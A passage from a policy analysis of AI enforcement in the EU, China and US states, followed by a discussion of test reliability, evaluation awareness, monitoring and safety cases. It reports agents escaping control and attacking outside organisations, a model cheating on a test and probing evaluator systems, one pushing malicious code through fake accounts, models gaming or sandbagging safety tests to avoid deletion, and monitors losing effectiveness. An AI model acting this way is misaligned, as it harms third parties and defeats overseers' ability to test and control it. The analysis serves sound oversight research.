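The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can fine a provider for refusing a request, even if the provider's model complies with the law (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't specify whether officials can demand a model's weights, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists weights, source code and the computers that host the model among the things they can ask for. It allows them as much access as the provider's own employees have, and they can make the provider switch off any logs that would record their test questions. The access has to suit the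 purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could still object that a request goes too far.

Article 93 allows stronger measures, under which the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. For instance, a developer might promise to rebuild its test environment, and the Commission would not have to prove that the old one was unlawful.

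How well a withdrawal works depends on how people get the model. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours. A company that has published the weights can take down the download page, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including a temporary ban from the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the provider must appear to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge this in court, because the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't mention interim measures, and an implementing regulation is only supposed to fill in the details of powers that the Act grants. The Commission could reply that a temporary ban is just a faster use of its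 power to restrict a model. No court has considered the question yet.

The last step is a fine, which requires intent or negligence. The limit is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with €50 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

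Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, but can't pass those secrets on to their client. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

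National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. Once the high-risk rules apply, fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small company the limit is the lower of the two. If the Lyon company that sells the hiring tool had a turnover of €4 million, it could be fined at most €120,000, which would hurt it far less than an order to withdraw its only product.

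### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating their models and reducing the risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office called these simple requests, though they weren't all that simple. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

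Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The choice of subjects makes sense because a provider can write a good risk framework and still run its tests on a badly secured network. According to the European Commission, its scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and how far people can monitor advanced models.

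The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

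On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission can close a case without a penalty.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies would probably cite the Act's research exemption, though lawyers disagree about how far it extends. OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the article that allows fines has applied only since 2 August, and EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case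 if it could show that the poor risk assessment continued after that date. Orders to correct the problem avoid this difficulty because they concern the company's future conduct.

Four months without a formal case isn't especially slow for the Commission. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million two years later. The AI Office also has a small staff for such cases. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety. A developer that releases a new model every few months could replace the model under investigation several times before a case as long as the one against X ended.

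### Chinese action against services

Before launch, Chinese officials can simply refuse to accept a chatbot's filing, without having to prove that it would cause harm.

After an AI service launches in China, officials often begin enforcement by summoning the company's managers to a meeting. Under Article 21 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, they can then issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The authorities can also order app stores to remove an app.

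The 2023 measures set no fines of their own, so officials rely on other laws. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to stop banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Chinese officials can order app stores to remove a company's app while they are still investigating, which cuts the company off from new customers. In a case unrelated to AI, the CAC ordered stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app in July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, because of how the app collected personal data. The CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan a year later.

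Chinese enforcement figures combine very different offences. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it said that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed 960,000 items of illegal content and penalised 3,700 accounts. The targets included services that hadn't completed the required filing, apps that create fake nude pictures, poorly managed training data, missing labels and people who sold lessons in using banned tools. The totals can't be used to work out how many of the products had an unsafe model.

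Two cases from Chongqing in 2024 illustrate the difference. In one district, officials ordered a company to stop offering a ChatGPT-based service because it had launched the service without an assessment or filing. The order is therefore not evidence that the model gave dangerous answers. In another district, officials warned the operator of an AI writing site and suspended the writing function for 15 days because the site had produced banned text.

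The second case concerned the model's output, but only because it included content that Chinese law forbids. Neither case concerned a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Enforcement resembles the filing tests in this respect, and a large number of penalties is evidence that officials are active, but not that they have found dangerous models.

### Penalties under the American state laws

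California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and not following the developer's own framework.

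New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. In Illinois, as in New York, the attorney general will enforce the state's law.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and would lose more by delaying a model for a day than by paying one penalty. But a court could find many violations in one episode, and a judgment that a developer lied about its safety measures might drive away customers and help other people sue it.

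In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) called the matter a possible first test of the law and quoted OpenAI as being "confident in our compliance". The group can publish its argument and send it to the attorney general, but it can't bring the case itself.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53. The cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on removing public nuisances, but not SB 53.

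The state says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. The company had also told the public that it tested its models under strict control, which the state calls misleading.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It fits the claim about misleading statements because the state can compare what OpenAI told customers with what its engineers did. This makes the lawsuit partly about assurance, since a developer's public description of its safeguards is often the only evidence customers have.

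A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a large number of people. Typical examples are a polluting factory or a blocked road, but California courts have applied the term more broadly. In a case against former makers of lead paint, they ordered three companies to pay for removing old paint from homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Bonta would have to convince a court that OpenAI's tests threaten the public in a comparable way. The lead was already in people's houses, whereas much of the harm that the state fears from AI agents, such as damage to power grids and hospitals, hasn't happened.

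The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 requires reports of certain incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services had already said that this incident didn't qualify. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It also lets a court order a company to change its conduct, while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties.

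Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The limit would be $200,000 if it counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled subscribers. In an earlier case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted so many violations that Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

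In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that figure is now in a public court document.

According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general. His first point has some merit, as Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar failures. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reports testimony to Congress that many developers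 rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. However, a common practice can still be careless, and the spokesman's reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled its customers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has had unusual influence over OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls the company and California supervises charities. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes more than a year of investigation and negotiation before the company restructured in October 2025, which led to concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. An attorney general couldn't use this power against a developer that has no charity in its corporate structure.

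Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office focuses on what ChatGPT does to its users, such as addiction among minors, and also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Both states' cases show that developers can face serious claims under general law, even where no statute mentions frontier models. Neither case had produced a judgment by the start of December.

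### The fight over state laws

President Trump's order of December 2025 is intended to eliminate state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, for example by interfering too much with trade between states. That argument is hard to make against SB 53, which treats Californian and outside developers alike and mainly asks them to publish documents. Developers can also bring constitutional claims, as xAI has done against California's training-data law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers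 haven't joined xAI in suing and have published the summaries that the law requires.

Congress could displace state laws far more reliably. The main proposals differ in how much they would put in place of the state rules:

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (rejected July 2025) | States could not enforce most of them | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Overrides some for three years | Federal duties for frontier developers |
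| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Blocks state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports | Federal versions of the same duties |
| FRONTIER Act (November 2026 revision) | Leaves stronger state laws in force | Federal duties as a minimum |

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that developers release the same model everywhere and that 50 sets of duties would waste effort without making anyone safer. This argument is weaker for frontier models than for other uses of AI, because only three states have frontier-model laws and those laws are very similar. It would be stronger if ten more states passed laws with different tests and deadlines.

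The California Attorney General's Office argued against the moratorium, saying that AI changes quickly and states can respond faster. The record so far supports this: three states have passed frontier laws and Congress has passed none. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further keeps that advantage but makes the rules less uniform. The July bill would have offered something in exchange for the state laws, but the moratorium would have left a gap until Congress acted, which might have taken years.

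The suits against OpenAI would probably survive most of these proposals, because the suits rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, which cover every industry, while such bills usually target rules written for AI. A developer could therefore be exempt from SB 53's reporting duties and still have to explain in court what its agents did. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and its outcome is much harder for a developer to predict than what a list of duties would require.

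### Proposed federal powers to stop a model

No federal statute lets officials hold back a frontier model solely because it is dangerous, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't change that. The administration did make Anthropic suspend access to one model, but other companies can't easily predict when it would force another suspension.

Among the proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would rely on emergency orders once a verifier has warned of an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and the MONITOR Act would rely on federal approval before release. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would know about a dangerous model earlier than under either bill.

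If an understaffed regulator must approve models before release, it delays all of them, including ones that would help doctors or repair software. If it relies on emergency orders instead, every model reaches the market, and the regulator may notice a dangerous one too late. The requirement that harm be "imminent" is also hard to meet. Evaluators might find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen without knowing of anyone who plans to try, and the developer could argue that nothing was about to happen.

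An order issued after release would be nearly useless against a model with published weights. Lawmakers who prefer emergency orders could address this by requiring a short waiting period before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a certain capability, without delaying other releases. The EU has a similar problem when a developer's full model report arrives only after release.

The power to order corrections to a model would often be more useful than the power to ban it. Officials might require a developer to repair a filter, limit a feature to vetted users or move its tests to a disconnected network. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission both powers, and Chinese officials routinely order corrections. A US regulator that could only ban models might hesitate to ban one that millions of people relied on at work.

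### Speed, publicity, appeals and political independence

The size of a fine is a poor guide to how strict a regulator is. China's largest fine for banned content is far smaller than the EU's 3% of turnover, but the CAC can shut down a Chinese company's entire service within days if the company displeases it. The Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

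| | European Commission | Chinese regulators | US state attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest way to stop a model | Interim ban, so far untested | Refusing a filing or suspending the service | Asking a court for an injunction |
| What the public learns | Little before a formal case opens | Lists of filed services, campaign totals and some individual cases | The complaint, usually on the day of filing |
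| Review by a court | After the decision | After the decision | Before any penalty, unless the company settles |
| Political position | Part of the EU's executive | Under the government and the Communist Party | Mostly elected |

Chinese officials are the fastest because they need no court and can act before launch. The interim ban could make the Commission nearly as fast, if it holds up. American states will probably be the slowest. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face and two months after announcing an investigation, and a trial could be years away.

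The public learns the most from the American procedure. Anyone can read the state's accusations against OpenAI, and OpenAI will have to answer them in public. We know what the EU's AI Office asked in August mainly from speeches and from a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Confidentiality encourages companies to hand over sensitive documents, but customers then can't tell whether a provider gave good answers. When officials in China refuse a company's filing, they and the company may be the only ones who know.

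In the EU, a provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Chinese law also allows companies to ask for an official review of a penalty and then to sue. The Chinese rights are weaker in practice, because the courts are under the Party's leadership and a company that sues its regulator will need that regulator to accept its next model. A filing that officials keep sending back for changes is even harder to contest, since there may be no final refusal to appeal. OpenAI is in a better position in California, where the state has to prove its case before it can collect a penalty.

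None of these enforcers is free from politics. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and may hesitate to punish American companies during a dispute. The CAC shares its staff with a Party body, and no separate authority checks its priorities. Bonta and his Florida counterpart answer to voters, which gives them a reason to pursue famous companies and popular causes. But they come from different parties and don't need permission from each other or the president, so a developer with friends in one government can't count on the others to leave it alone.

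## How much the required evidence shows about a model

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has met every duty that applies to it. Chinese officials have accepted its chatbot's filing, the AI Office has its model report, and nobody has found a false statement in either. A customer can then be fairly sure that the company kept the right records and that the model passed certain tests. How well those results predict the model's behavior for that customer depends on how good the tests were.

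### Reliability, validity and coverage

A test is reliable if someone who repeats it gets about the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Testers can calculate that kind of error, such as the two points either way around China's 90% pass mark. Differences in method are a bigger problem. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each hacking task in a set on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%. Another who allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report about 67%. If the developer's risk tier starts at 30%, only the second tester will find that the model has reached it. No state law sets the number of attempts.

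A test is valid if it measures the property that the law names. The Lyon company from earlier sections compared its hiring tool with the judgments of experienced recruiters, so its 90% score measures agreement with them. The score doesn't show that the people on the shortlist would do the job well, and a tool that had learned the recruiters' prejudices could also score highly.

A model can also get its score in a way the testers didn't intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, describes a hacking test that no model could solve because it had been set up wrongly. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. It did no damage. A tester who looks only at final answers will record a successful cheat as skill.

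Coverage is how closely a test resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, points out that developers often choose test prompts that are likely to cause failures. The resulting scores, like those from China's question banks, don't show how often ordinary users will encounter failures. A test can also leave out whole areas of use, such as conversations in Polish or ones that last for weeks.

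A multiple-choice virology exam is reliable, because a model will get nearly the same score every time, but it has the other two problems. It measures knowledge, whereas the law addresses practical help, and someone planning an attack would not use a model to answer exam questions.

### What a thousand clean trials show

Say an evaluator sends the model 1,000 independent requests for dangerous help and it refuses all of them. If the model's true chance of failing on each request is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

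(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

This matches the earlier rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials. The model could therefore still fail up to 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
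| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer can automatically test a model on 100,000 written questions, but it can't run a biology trial with 100,000 human novices. Even 100 novices would be a large trial, and if none succeeded, the true success rate could still be 3%. The statistical evidence is therefore weakest for some of the risks that worry lawmakers most.

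Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each ten times, the model may respond the same way to all ten versions. The test would then provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, and the first row of the table would apply.

The calculation also depends on future requests resembling those in the test, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to similar requests. If 0.3% of attempts get past a model's refusals, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That person can then reuse whatever worked and share it with others, so a failure that was rare in the test can become common within a day.

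Ordinary customers change how they use a model too, without meaning any harm. A model that answered questions in spring may be running a company's accounts by autumn. Longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step has about a 39% chance of making at least one in a 500-step task. If the developer updates the model, a clean record from the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

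### Benchmarks derived from legal texts

Some researchers have tried to improve validity by starting from the law. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the EU AI Act into technical requirements for language models. They took six principles from the Act, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, and listed properties under each that are measurable in principle. They marked whether the law requires each property of high-risk systems, all general-purpose models or only those with systemic risk, and then attached existing benchmarks to the properties.

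The researchers ran the tests on 12 models and found none that fully complied. Smaller models generally did badly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did badly on fairness. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so the scores are out of date, but the measurement problems the researchers had are still relevant.

The Act's principles call for "appropriate traceability and explainability", but the researchers found no suitable technical tools for testing this in a language model, and the word "appropriate" leaves unclear how much explanation is enough. They did find benchmarks for privacy, but these were often so simple and brittle that the results were inconclusive. Benchmarks cannot test duties that concern the company rather than the model, such as keeping logs for six months or putting somebody in charge of quality.

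A more recent benchmark, from September 2026, covers Chinese law as well. In *EADC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 13 Chinese and EU legal texts to produce 4,435 questions on discrimination, fairness, privacy and values. Language models wrote most of the questions, and legal experts reviewed and corrected them. Many of the questions hide the legal problem, for instance by splitting an illegal task into steps that look harmless, and a good answer has to identify it. Covering the points an answer should include makes up 60% of the score, and avoiding things it shouldn't include makes up the other 40%.

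The table shows some of the results for the 24 models tested. The fairness and values columns cover only questions whose wording disguises the problem.

| | Fairness | Values | Overall, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 82 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 79 | 73 |
| Legal experts | 71 | 60 | 73 |
| Intern-S2-Preview (best open-weight model) | 32 | 73 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 65 | 33 |

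Most models did far worse on fairness than on values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that general moral principles are common in training data, while fairness in the legal sense requires knowledge of specific rules.

The comparison with human experts is weak because three experts answered only about 2% of the questions, and a scoring system that rewards completeness is likely to mark down their brief explanations. Under the formula, an empty answer should score 40, because it includes none of the required points but breaks none of the prohibitions. Ten of the 24 models scored less than that. A low score may still identify a model that gives bad legal advice, but it would be rash to read a score of 33 as "one-third compliant".

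The benchmark also has a validity problem. It tests whether a model can spot a legal risk in a question, but a model that does this well could still rank women below equally qualified men. It does not cover cybersecurity, human oversight or catastrophic risk. A developer could use the benchmark to find weak points but not to show compliance with the AI Act or China's rules.

### Models that suspect a test

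Relying on test results assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Researchers call a model "evaluation aware" if it can tell the two apart, and there is now a lot of evidence that many models can.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Such suspicion undermines a test only if its level differs between testing and real work, because a model that was equally suspicious in both settings would have no reason to behave differently in them.

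A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only these disclosures would have badly underestimated the model's awareness of being tested.

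*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 as another model that can detect such tests. China's filing tests could be easy to recognise, since companies draw them from banks of questions about a published list of risks.

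Researchers can examine an open-weight model's internal activity to see whether it differs between test prompts and real ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, and the probes could separate the two kinds of prompt. The model therefore represents the difference internally, though this doesn't prove that the difference affects its behavior.

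The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that adjusted their behaviour to pass tests would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

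A small experiment on an Anthropic model fits this finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That sentence told the model both that it was being tested and what the test was for. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The paper describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

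Awareness of being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Newer models behaved better in the investigations that followed, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator who received only the scores couldn't tell which explanation was right.

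Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks when it takes the work to be real and on 0.1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of trials. The measured rate will be:

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2% ≈ 0.18%

If the model never treats real use as a possible test, the true rate is about 11 times higher than the measured rate. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. In the cases that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the tests overstated the rate, so a regulator can't correct every result by multiplying it by 11.

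A model can hide a skill during testing but can't fake one it lacks, so a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is stronger evidence than a low one. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Yet developers rely on low scores when they argue that a model is safe to release.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that models' awareness of being tested undermines the basis of evaluations. It also argues that this awareness will become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it.

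### Several kinds of evidence together

Developers can reply that nobody should rely on a single test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which people look for ways to make the model misbehave.

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each independently miss 20% of faults, together they will miss only 0.8%. But if the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of being observed, all three checks could miss the same faults, and a regulator would learn little more from three reports than from one.

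One way to make a model less likely to suspect a test is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the faults in these replies to forecast how common each kind would be after release. In these simulations, the models suspected a test about as rarely as they did with real users.

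The forecasts were useful but uneven. In the 13 cases where a fault's frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times, compared with seven for a set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better on average than assuming no change. It also underestimated one form of cheating, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

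A simulation of ordinary use reveals little about how a model handles rare requests. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or one reply in 33,000. A chatbot that gives 10 million replies a day could have a fault just below that level and produce almost 300 bad replies daily. OpenAI notes in its own comparison that targeted tests can examine far rarer behaviour. A developer therefore needs both simulations and targeted tests, because few ordinary users ask about subjects such as nerve agents.

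### Monitoring in use

Once a model is on the market, a company can monitor what it does. This largely solves the problem of coverage, but monitoring can raise many false alarms and often detects a fault only after the harm has happened. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million daily conversations contain a serious fault. A monitor that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will raise about 101,000 alarms a day, of which only 900 are real. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 conversations for every fault they found.

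Researchers also do not know how well monitors work on advanced agents. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Companies often use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning, which works only while the reasoning gives a reasonably accurate account of what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from UK AISI's tests that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A developer that justifies a release by promising to monitor the model should therefore have to show how many planted faults its monitor catches, and repeat the test for each new model.

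### Tests that someone else chooses

CAISI's private benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4 Pro suggest that a model's results can depend considerably on who chooses the questions. But even when an outsider sets the test, the model may recognise that it is being tested, especially if the outsider has to invent the material.

Developers have a large advantage over outside evaluators because they hold users' real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use these for privacy reasons. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute, and their forecasts were weaker but still informative. A regulator could also choose the method and have the developer run it on private conversations under supervision, handing over only the totals. This would give the regulator more realistic evidence without it reading anyone's chats, though it would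 need to check that the developer hadn't left out conversations that reflected badly on the model.

### Safety cases

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that something is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack. The supporting claims would be that novices gain little from the model, that its filter stops most dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

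Reviewers can then see which claim the argument depends on and challenge it. If the developer used the filter to justify the release but tested the filter only in English, the gap is obvious. The EU's model report has some of these features, because it has to justify the release. The American state laws require summaries of risk assessments, but not an argument connecting them to the release decision.

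A clear structure doesn't make the evidence better. If the main claim depends on five supporting claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are true. People may also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating a year without a disaster as proof that its safeguards work.

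### Costs and effects on safety

Most compliance cost figures are forecasts. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is 5% to 8% of the Lyon company's annual turnover of €4 million, while a large company could spread the cost over dozens of products. These estimates predate the final Act, the standards and the Omnibus, so the real costs could be quite different.

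For the largest developers, delaying a release may cost more than the paperwork. If a new model would bring in $2 billion a year, a four-week delay would cost about $150 million in sales, far more than a $5 million audit. Regulators therefore have a good reason to let testing begin well before the planned release date.

Rules can do harm that never appears in a company's accounts. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimated that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have had little value, and an app is much cheaper to make than a frontier model. The finding is still a warning for small companies that build on other people's models, like the Lyon company.

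There is less evidence on whether the requirements improve safety. The Gujarat experiment on pollution audits showed that better assurance can change what companies do. No one can have measured this effect yet for the EU's high-risk rules or the Illinois audits, because neither applies before the end of 2027. Studies of published frameworks and of New York City's bias audits describe what companies disclosed, but not whether anyone was safer as a result.

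California's frontier law has applied since January 2026, but its effect is very hard to isolate. It covers only a few developers, which release the same models everywhere, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with. A series of incidents with escaped agents occurred in 2026, more likely because models became more capable than because developers had to publish documents. A simple comparison of 2025 and 2026 would still probably make the law look harmful.

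Singer and colleagues hope that federal officials will learn from California's law. For that to happen, the state needs to record outcomes as well as documents, but its annual incident reports will not identify the models involved.

European authorities will have a better opportunity with hiring tools, because there are many more providers. After December 2027, they could inspect the files of randomly chosen providers, then test every provider's tool on the same job applications a year later. If the inspected providers' tools treated applicants more fairly than the others, the inspections would probably be the reason. There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, so regulators will have to learn by investigating individual failures.
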